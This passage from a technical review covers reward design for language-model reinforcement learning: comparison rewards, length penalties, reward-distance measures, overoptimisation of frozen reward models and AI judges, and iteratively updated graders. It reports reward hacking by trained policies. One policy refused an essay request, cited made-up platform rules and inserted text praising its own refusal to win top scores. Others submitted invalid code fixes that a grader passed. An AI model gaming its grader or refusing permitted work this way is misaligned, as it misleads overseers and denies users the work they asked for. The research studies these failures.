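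Wang and colleagues' solution is to compare every response throughout training with the same eight answers, which a frozen reference policy wrote beforehand. A drawback they do not discuss is that once the policy beats all eight every time, every response gets the same reward and learning stops. The team then needs stronger reference answers, which again change the reward.

Another tested version ranks the policy's responses against each other and gives each response 0.1 per win. With eight responses there are 28 pairs and one win per pair, so the average reward is always 0.35, whether the policy improves or collapses.

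On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with fixed answers from GPT-4, the usual comparison reward scored 35.8%, ranking within the group scored 38.7%, and the frozen opponents scored 39.4%. With a smaller reward model, ranking within the group was slightly ahead, at 36.4% against 35.8%. Wang and colleagues did not try the eight-opponent method with opponents from the current policy, so their results support using rankings more strongly than freezing the opponents.

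### Length penalties and schedules

Developers often subtract a penalty for long responses to save computation. This deliberately changes which response is best, but too large a penalty can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the penalty is 0.2 per 1,000 tokens. A correct solution of 6,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is worse than a wrong one of 500 tokens at −0.1. If responses can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the penalty must stay below 0.125 per 1,000 tokens to guarantee that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

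Under GRPO, even a tiny length penalty can determine the advantages. If four correct responses have 1,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. A penalty ten times larger would give the same advantages. As the policy improves, more groups become entirely correct, and in those groups it learns only from length. Groups in which every response is wrong have the same problem, unless the penalty applies only to correct responses.

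A schedule that raises the penalty gradually from zero therefore takes effect abruptly. An all-correct group produces no update until the penalty is large enough to notice, and then it produces a full-sized one. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the effect of small penalties small, but the scale of the reward would matter again.

Scheduled penalties also distort the training curve. If a policy stays at 60% accuracy and 3,000 tokens per response while the penalty rises from 0 to 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, its average reward falls from 0.60 to 0.30. This is reward drift, even though the team planned it. Logging accuracy and length separately lets the team recompute every checkpoint's reward with the same penalty. Changing the penalty at only a few recorded steps, like the phases in Keddouri and colleagues' study, also keeps average rewards comparable between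 those steps.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers have tried to measure how far apart two reward functions are when the change between them is neither harmless nor obviously large. Subtracting one set of scores from the other is misleading, because doubling a reward can change the scores a lot without changing how it ranks policies.

Gleave and colleagues developed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which first removes potential-based shaping. For each step from s to s′ by action a, it computes

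C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. The added averages cancel any potential attached to s or s′. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which ignores shifts and positive scaling, and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have distance 0 and exact opposites have distance 1.

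A small EPIC distance limits how much return the agent loses under reward A if it follows the best policy for reward B. The loss is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of reward A. K must be large enough that no step is more than K times as common under either best policy as in the sample used to compute the distance. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on D is already 1,600K times the size of the reward, so the guarantee says little unless the distance is tiny.

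*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also needs reward values for steps that may be impossible. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) takes account of how the environment works. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes are equivalent to 0 and 2, because the average is the same. Skalse and Abate had proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by such redistribution, potential-based shaping and positive scaling. STARC removes all three differences before measuring the distance between reward functions.

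Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between two rewards bounds, from above and below, the worst-case loss from optimising one instead of the other. A large distance therefore shows that optimising the wrong reward can do serious damage. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, since the choice of reward makes no difference where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by using the rules of a particular environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version of the scale on which 0 means that two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards lie near 0.5 on this scale, so 0.4 is not a small distance.

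These guarantees are hard to obtain for language models. EPIC's formula pairs states at random, which produces impossible steps, such as a half-written proof turning into a half-written poem when one token is added. A reward model trained on complete responses has no meaningful score for such a step. Coverage is an even bigger obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. If the sample covers them evenly and the best policy always gives the same response, K is also about 10⁴⁷⁰.

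A rougher version is feasible. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when rewards depend only on the state reached, the EPIC distance between two of them depends on their ordinary correlation. For graders that score finished responses, a team can similarly sample several responses per prompt, subtract each grader's average score for that prompt, and correlate the resulting scores. The result holds only for responses like those in the sample, so two graders that agree almost perfectly on the policy's current responses may disagree on those it writes after another thousand training steps.

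## Fixed reward models and AI judges under optimisation

Freezing a reward model or an AI judge prevents reward drift, but its scores can still become less valid as the policy changes. The policy begins to produce responses unlike those on which developers fitted and tested the grader, and training reinforces the ones the grader overrates and discourages the ones it underrates. Overrated responses therefore become more common.

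### How selection favours overrated responses

The effect appears even without training. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes n responses to a prompt and the grader picks the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out a simple case in which scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the chosen response has an expected true quality of

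ρ × E[highest of n scores].

With 16 responses, the highest score averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.5, that response's true quality averages only 0.88 above the mean, so its score is about 0.88 too high. With 1,000 responses, the highest score averages 3.24 and the true quality 1.62, so the overestimate almost doubles.

In this model, more selection still gives better responses, but the gain is half of what a perfect grader would achieve. True quality starts to fall only if the grader's errors are worse among the highest-scoring responses. For example, a judge's preference for long answers does little harm when it chooses among answers of one to three paragraphs, since the longer ones may well be more complete. When it chooses among thousands of answers, it may pick one that repeats itself for ten pages.

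Reddy M and Karmakar produced such a fall in a small test. The task was to find a short program, built from six operations such as adding 1 or squaring, that matched a set of input–output examples. Their learned grader scored programs using only their length and the operations and pairs of operations they contained. The programs it picked improved until n reached about 512, but at n = 2,048 they matched only 10% of the examples, compared with 8% for a random pick and 83% for programs picked by a grader that ran them. In a much larger space of programs, the learned grader's results levelled off instead of falling, so a decline is not inevitable at the amounts of selection they could test.

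### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic account of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with human labels would have required a huge number of them, so they used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised a policy against a frozen proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

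They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The change in the gold score closely followed one of two formulas:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the benefit. Researchers have to estimate both from data for each method and proxy.

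With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula becomes d − 0.1d². Its slope is 1 − 0.2d, so the gold score peaks at d = 5, 2.5 above its starting value, and falls back to that starting value by d = 10.

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n selection is about log n − 1. Reaching the peak at d = 5 would therefore take about 200 billion responses per prompt, far more than anyone would sample. If β is 0.25 instead, the peak moves to d = 2, which takes only about 150 responses. Whether overoptimisation is a practical problem thus depends heavily on β, which a team can't know without some gold scores.

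The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It bends more gently than the best-of-n curve because log d grows more slowly than d, but this does not make reinforcement learning safer. Reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy for as long as training continues, while best-of-n only selects among the original policy's responses, and its d grows extremely slowly with n.

Later experiments have reproduced the basic pattern with other graders. Reddy M and Karmakar report a GRPO run in which a frozen reward model's score climbed while the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. A larger study of AI judges also found that the gold score rose and then fell, but in some of its runs the gold score kept rising to the end, for a reason that casts doubt on the gold score itself.

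### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adapted the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

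Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues froze each judge and trained three policies against it for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked its reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the drop.

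With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A team that looked only at these curves would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the policies' responses. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write essays. It then added a line suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented set of rules that banned this exact request. The gold judge gave the response a 9. The policy used the same strategy consistently across the 100 or so responses they inspected, and rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against it did not help.

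The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from another model. In creative writing, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above the much stronger Gemini 2.5. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, just below OpenAI's o3. This policy also used misleading text, including made-up requirements that its own response met.

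The judges' accuracy before training would not have predicted any of this. The table shows how closely five of them agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement, and how the policies' gold scores later changed.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
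| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

The gold score kept rising only where the small judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues infer that such detailed supervision can be critical. Another possible explanation is that the small judges also learned the gold judge's weaknesses, so the same tricks worked on both. The responses Liu and colleagues inspected fit this explanation better, because if the small judge had merely become more accurate, the policy should have had to write good essays to get its score of 9.

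The study also shows a weakness in the experimental design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced. A rising gold score is evidence of better responses only if the policy hasn't also learned to fool the gold grader.

### Reward models that predict test results

Software tasks offer a firmer standard, because researchers can run the tests. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to predict test results, so that coding agents could be trained without setting up the separate software environment that each project's tests require. The model reads the bug report, a known correct fix, the agent's fix and the tests, writes a simulated test report, and gives a reward of 1 if it predicts that every test will pass.

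They trained one version to reason step by step before writing the report and another to write it directly. In a comparison using 4,000 examples, the reasoning version predicted the real verdict correctly 71.2% of the time and the direct version 57.8%.

The difference was larger in reinforcement learning. With the reasoning version, average reward rose steadily and the agent's attempts became slightly shorter. With the direct version, the attempts suddenly became much shorter after step 20 because the policy had learned to submit brief, invalid fixes that the reward model mistakenly passed.

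Sun and colleagues then ran real tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source projects. Their 32-billion-parameter agent solved 52.0% before reinforcement learning with the reasoning version of the reward model and 55.0% afterwards. The gain is modest, but it does not depend on the reward model's scores.

The 32-billion-parameter version of the reward model still gave the wrong verdict on about a quarter of held-out attempts at these problems, and 22% of the fixes it passed would have failed the real tests. A fixed grader can evidently be useful even when it passes this many bad fixes, as long as the policy doesn't find an easy way to produce them on demand. The grader's random mistakes partly average out over many responses, but a policy can learn to exploit a mistake that the grader makes every time.

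A judge can also become harder to fool if it looks at different evidence. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team describes two ways to grade web pages. A static judge inspects the source code, and a policy can raise its reward by writing ever longer code. An interactive judge opens the page in a browser and uses it as a visitor would, so it can discover, for example, that a menu with fifty lines of code doesn't open when clicked. The Qwen team reports that the interactive judge resists the length exploit, since extra code helps only if it changes how the page looks or behaves.

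### The shelf life of a judge

In all these experiments, the policy's responses became unfamiliar to the grader while training also selected for the grader's errors. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of unfamiliar responses separately in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from stronger models that had not been trained against the judges.

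The weaker models solved about 25% of the competition maths problems and the stronger ones about 45%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model. The judge got credit only if it picked the correct solution with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

Singh, Xu and colleagues trained nine judges, using three methods on each of three base models. On new questions, all nine were less accurate on solutions from stronger models than on those from weaker models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that judges trained on older responses struggle with responses from newer models.

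A simpler explanation for much of the drop is that stronger models' mistakes are probably harder to spot, whatever the judge has seen before. In the paper's own data, the three base models, before any training as judges, also did worse on the stronger models' solutions, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the untrained ones.

A second comparison gives better evidence that judges go out of date, because it changes only the judge's training data. On the stronger models' solutions, judges trained on such solutions were on average about 4 points more accurate (range 0.3 to 7.6) than judges trained on the weaker models' solutions.

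An old judge loses accuracy on new kinds of response, but the loss here was a few points, far less than the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw. Maths pairs and open-ended requests are hard to compare, but the contrast suggests that unfamiliar responses alone do limited damage, and that much more comes from training a policy against the judge, which pushes the policy towards responses the judge gets wrong. A team that tests its judge on a newer model's responses before training will miss the damage caused by this optimisation.

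### When a cheap judge is good enough

A fixed judge can make many errors without ruining the policy trained with it. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 12 AI judges on grading responses to medical, legal and financial questions. Each question had a rubric of criteria, such as whether the response gives a particular warning. The judge decided which criteria the response met, and the reward was a weighted sum of those decisions.

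They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical questions, and also trained the largest on the other two subjects. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which were more expensive and had not supplied rewards in training, then scored the trained policies.

When Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, was the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policies scored on average only 0.010 below those trained with the best judge in each setting, on a scale where a perfect response gets 1. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy gave an average gap of 0.027. Either choice would cut the estimated cost of grading by about 99% compared with using the three expensive models.

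Some losses were larger than the averages. On the full mix of medical questions, the second approach had a gap of 0.062, so the policy missed more than half of the improvement that the best judge would have given it. Plesner and colleagues also picked Gemma after seeing how well each judge's policies performed, so someone choosing in advance should expect a gap larger than 0.010. They did not repeat the runs under controlled conditions to measure random variation, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

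F1 measured each judge's agreement with the three expensive models. It combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of met criteria that the judge finds. F1 helped identify very weak judges but did not rank the others correctly. On the full mix of medical questions, GPT oss 20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20, but its policy scored 0.37 and Grok's scored 0.46.

Two of the judges made policies worse. LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of only 0.54 on the hard medical questions, somewhat improved the 8-billion-parameter policy but left the 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below where it had started.

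The other failure is more worrying because F1 did not predict it. Qwen3 8B had an F1 of about 0.76 as a judge, the same as Gemma 4 26B. Training with Gemma produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter policies on the hard medical questions, while the policy trained with Qwen3 8B ended up worse than the untrained model. In the Qwen3 run, the policy had started from the same model that judged it. A model may be bad at noticing faults it tends to make itself, but Plesner and colleagues did not establish the cause.

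The way GRPO uses rewards explains part of the mismatch between agreement and results. Suppose four responses deserve rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. A judge that scores each one 0.2 too high is wrong every time but does no harm, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the GRPO update. If another judge scores the last three correctly but gives the first 0.8, it makes only one mistake, yet training reinforces the worst response most strongly.

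### Why the studies reach different results

Liu and colleagues found that every non-reasoning judge they tested failed, while Plesner and colleagues found that most of the cheap judges they tried worked well. Both findings can be right because the teams gave their policies different opportunities to exploit the judge.

The most obvious difference is training length. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps and Liu and colleagues for up to 1,200. Gold scores typically rise before they fall, so a run that stops early enough will look successful even with a judge that would eventually fail. The step counts are not directly comparable, though, because Plesner and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high. The policy in *SWE-World* began to exploit its weaker reward model after only 20 steps, so no number of steps is safe for every grader.

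Detailed rubrics may also have helped. A response can more easily mislead a judge about its overall quality than about whether it mentions a drug interaction. But rubrics are not enough by themselves, since the 14-billion-parameter judge that received rubrics from the gold judge still failed. It had to give a single score for the whole rubric without reasoning. Plesner and colleagues' judges assessed each criterion separately and could reason briefly first, which might matter more than the rubric itself.

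Some of the successful policies may also have learned to exploit their judges in ways the three expensive models did not detect. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, not on what each policy wrote after training, and they did not specifically test for exploitation. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but that sample is too small to rule out a weakness that appears mainly in the responses of a heavily trained policy.

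Plesner and colleagues' three held-out judges come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so a trick would have to work on all three to go completely unnoticed in the averages. In Liu and colleagues' study, the gold judge and the benchmark judge that the policy fooled were both OpenAI models, which may share weaknesses. Undetected hacking is therefore a less likely explanation for Plesner and colleagues' results than the short training runs. Longer runs with the same judges would show how much of the success depends on stopping early.

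## Rewards that are updated during training

Stopping training early limits the damage from a flawed grader, but it also prevents the policy from learning whatever it still could have. Developers can instead repair the grader and continue training. As the policy changes, its new responses expose grading errors that nobody could have found in the original data. People label some of these responses, and the developers refit the grader on them.

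In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) showed why a reward model might need to be updated during training. They froze reward models that had learned from human feedback to score play in Atari games, then trained new agents against them. In some games the predicted reward climbed while the agent's real score stayed low or fell. The agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and the model was no longer receiving human feedback that could correct the error.

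### One cycle of iterated RLHF

Language model developers soon began to train in rounds as well, a method called iterated RLHF. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, people choose the better one in each pair, and the developers fit a new reward model to these choices, freeze it and train the policy against it. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic this way, and Meta's team used the same method for *Llama 2* (2023).

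The fitting usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is

1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a))),

where R is the reward model's score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

If the first round's responses contain almost no invented citations, the reward model's scores for them will be unreliable. If those scores are too high, the policy learns to invent citations. The second round's pairs then contain many invented citations, people reject them, and the new reward model gives them low scores.

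Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well iterated RLHF works over four rounds. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a large gold reward model in place of human labellers. It had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and the reward models used for training had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps of PPO. Most of the results are averages over eight runs.

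In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies that had moved just as far still had positive gold scores if each round restarted from the original policy. The reward model's scores were also much closer to the gold scores by then. The gains shrank each round and mostly levelled off after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every setting.

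Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds so far gave much better policies than using only the latest round. A mixed sample from all rounds, no larger than a single round, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. The advantage therefore came mainly from having more data, up to four times as much by the last round.

However, iteration also helped when the amount of data stayed the same. A reward model fitted only to the latest round used no more comparisons than the first-round model, and the policy restarted from the same point. Yet the policy's gold score no longer collapsed at large divergences, probably because the gold model had labelled responses that were more relevant. This comparison is the study's best evidence that a grader needs fresh examples.

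Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models themselves. They averaged the scores of all the models so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With the smaller reward models, averaging either the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the latest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both came close to the results of pooling the data by the fourth round, but these two methods have to run every old reward model on every response.

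The policy's starting point in each round mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards the previous round's training. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had narrowed the range of responses it produced, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

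A better grader does not by itself fix a policy that has exploited the old one. A team that discovers such exploitation should also go back to an earlier checkpoint.

In this study, the gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the labels always matched the final test. Human labellers disagree with each other and with themselves, which probably makes the gains smaller in practice.

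### A grader that learns at every step

Iterated RLHF changes the reward a few times in a project, whereas *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) changes it at every training step. Its reward model takes a maths problem, the reference answer and the response as input, and gives the response a score between 0 and 1.

They wanted a learned grader because the rule-based checker Math-Verify rejects too many correct solutions. On a set of labelled responses, it passed only 345 of 549 correct ones, or 63%. But of the 360 responses that it did pass, those 345 were correct, which is 96%. Its passes are therefore a good source of examples for training a more flexible grader. Each training step goes like this:

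1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. For each problem, the program picks at random one response that Math-Verify passes.
3. A language model rewrites this response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that it now fails.
4. An update to the reward model widens the gap between its scores for the original and the altered copy. If the program cannot build a pair for a problem, it skips that problem.

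Hong and colleagues compared this with two fixed graders, Math-Verify and a frozen copy of their own reward model. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Math-Verify | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.9% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

The paper reports an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five scores in that row average 29.2%. Both figures are very poor. The frozen model's reward jumped to almost 1 at around step 120, while accuracy fell. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

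Updating clearly kept the learned grader from failing, but it is much less clear that the updated grader beat the fixed verifier. Its advantage is 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama, and chance differences between training runs could easily be that large. The updated grader also depends on the fixed verifier, Math-Verify, which selects every correct example and checks every wrong one, so the reward model still learns from a fixed standard.

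New versions of the reward model don't have to pass a test before they are used. Hong and colleagues did track the model's accuracy on VerifyBench, the labelled set that Yan and colleagues built, and it stayed at about 89.7%. This is only limited reassurance, because the policy exploited the frozen copy, whose accuracy on VerifyBench was almost the same and could not change during training.

### Testing an update before using it

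Open-ended tasks have no verifier like Math-Verify to supply reliable examples. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on creative writing and role-play, with an AI judge as the grader. It allowed changes to the criteria, the way the judge scores each one, and the formula that combines the scores. The scoring method can matter as much as the criteria. If the policy starts to make up statistics, a new criterion about accuracy may barely lower a response's overall score, but a specific penalty for made-up statistics can lower it a lot.

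Every five training steps, an AI agent reviews recent responses and their scores. It looks for signs that the policy is exploiting the reward, for faults that the criteria miss, and for groups of responses with nearly equal scores. If it finds no clear problem, the reward stays the same. Otherwise, the agent proposes several alternative rewards, each of which is applied to the same recent responses as the current reward.

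The program adopts the alternative that best corrects the faulty scores, as long as it preserves the scores of sound responses and the differences within groups. The program keeps the current version if no alternative improves on it. The reward then stays fixed until the next review.

Three AI judges that had supplied no training rewards scored the finished policies. The table gives their average scores.

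| Reward during training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| New criteria added from the policy's responses | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Criteria built by comparing responses | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final EvoRS version, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

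EvoRS beat the best fixed rubric by less than half a point in writing and by more than five points in role-play, where training with fixed rubrics left the policy slightly worse than it was before training. The role-play pattern was the same for a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.5 before training, 62.0 with fixed rubrics and 66.4 with EvoRS.

The two other methods that changed their criteria did no better than the fixed rubrics, so changing the reward isn't enough. Testing the changes appears to matter. When Li and colleagues stopped comparing alternatives, the role-play score dropped by 3.2 points, and when they removed the option to reject every alternative, it dropped by 1.8. The writing score dropped by less than 0.2 points in both cases.

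The last row of the table gives the results of using the final reward from the start of training. They were much worse in role-play, and Li and colleagues conclude that even a comprehensive fixed reward can't replace one that changes along with the policy. The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the agent had fitted this reward to the faults of a policy late in training, and the reward may not distinguish well between responses from a policy early in training. A fixed reward designed for the whole run might do better.

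### How a grader forgets old faults

Refitting a grader only on current responses can undo earlier fixes. Suppose a policy used to invent citations but stopped after training with a refitted grader. Later batches contain no invented citations, so nothing in the grader's training data keeps the scores for them low. Those scores may gradually rise until the policy starts inventing citations again.

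Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, studied this problem in a method for copying a stronger model. A small "student" model learns from written responses by GPT-5 Chat, the "teacher". A grader learns to score the teacher's response to a prompt above the student's, and its score serves as the student's reward in GRPO. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal grader's score for a response y is

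log(T(y) / S(y)) + a constant for the prompt,

where T(y) is how often the teacher gives that response and S(y) is how often it appears among the student responses on which the grader trains.

Suppose that responses are either good or have one particular fault, which appears in 1% of the teacher's responses and 30% of the student's. An ideal grader then scores a good response 3.75 higher than a faulty one. Once training has reduced the student's rate to 1%, an ideal grader fitted to the student's current responses scores both kinds equally, so the fault is not penalized until it becomes more common again. If half of the student responses in the grader's data come from the earlier period, a good response still scores 2.90 higher.

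Their remedy is to keep a pool of 4,096 recent pairs of teacher and student responses and draw half of each grader training batch from it. The stored pairs replace fresh ones, so the grader trains on the same number of examples as before. The student still learns only from its own fresh responses.

Ma and colleagues tested two students with three judges on four sets of prompts. Each score was the student's percentage of the points the judge gave to the student's response and a reference response combined, so 50 meant a tie. The pool raised the average score over the four sets by between 1.0 and 2.0 points, compared with a grader that used only current responses. All 24 comparisons favoured the pool, but they are not independent because they share prompts and models. In one run that the team logged in detail, the grader without a pool did worse than chance six times at telling the teacher's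 responses from the student's new ones, while the grader with the pool did so once.

These results are consistent with less forgetting, but a steadier reward could have helped for other reasons. By the team's count, the pool also covers only 16 of the 748 training steps in the main runs, so it would not preserve a fault from several hundred steps earlier. Keeping all the comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues did in their best setting, protects for longer, but fitting the reward model then takes more computation each round.

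Old examples can also mislead. In the hypothetical case above, the student already matches the teacher, yet the pool still produces a gap of 2.90. Ma and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between making the reward steadier and keeping it unbiased. Continuing to penalize invented citations does little harm, but continuing to penalize long answers might, if they were a fault early in training and later became useful.

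### When the policy grades itself

Self-grading is the extreme case of a changing reward. The same model writes the responses and grades them, so every update to the policy also changes the grader.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords, using its own judgments as the reward. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward depended on how many items the policy judged its response to have met. Because a program can check such instructions exactly, the team could also measure the policy's actual success on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions. Its success rate fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

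The model can earn a higher reward by writing better responses or by approving responses more readily. The same parameters control both, and nothing in the objective favours writing better responses. Once the model approves nearly everything, which Dash and colleagues call *always-yes collapse*, its rewards hardly distinguish good responses from bad ones. The model is also likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response it tends to write.

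A weak judge alone does not explain the collapse. When Dash and colleagues instead used the starting model as a separate, frozen judge, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, about the same as before training. The two runs differ in length, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the same judge does not improve the policy when frozen and harms it when the two change together.

The team then added three stabilisers. It trained the model's judging on examples with known labels, and on recent responses for which the model's own repeated verdicts largely agreed. It also penalised approvals of individual items in responses that had failed overall. With eight verdicts per checklist item, the policy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. That run was much shorter than the one that collapsed, so it doesn't show that the stabilisers keep long training runs stable.

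The policy did better with a fixed outside judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scoring 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500. Self-grading avoids running this second model, but in these experiments it lost most of the improvement.

### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Majority voting is a simpler form of self-grading for problems with short answers. The policy attempts each problem several times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

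Suppose majority voting rewards a policy for giving the most common answer to each of 100 problems. On 60 problems, the most common answer is right, and 60% of responses give it. On the other 40, the most common answer is wrong, and only 20% of responses are right. The policy's overall accuracy is 44%. Training pushes the policy towards the most common answer on each problem, so accuracy rises to 60% if every response ends up agreeing with the vote. Majority voting can therefore help at first without any outside information.

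The same process eliminates the right answer on the other 40 problems, and once the policy stops producing it, no reward can bring it back. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this failure and lists earlier remedies, such as checking answers with outside tools, weighting votes by confidence and choosing problems by difficulty.

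The example above ends with a gain, but longer training can undo it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) summarises experiments in which accuracy falls over long runs while agreement keeps rising. In extreme cases, the policy gives the same answer to every problem, so its agreement is perfect. The paper attributes this to parameters that different problems share. A parameter that matters for only one problem is reinforced by that problem alone, while every problem can reinforce a general preference for one answer, such as 7.

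This explanation fits a result the paper cites from earlier work, in which training on up to 128 problems was stable but with 512 or more the policy consistently hacked the reward. The result is surprising because larger training sets normally make learning more reliable. Under this explanation, adding problems strengthens the push on the shared preference without changing the push towards the right answer on any single problem.

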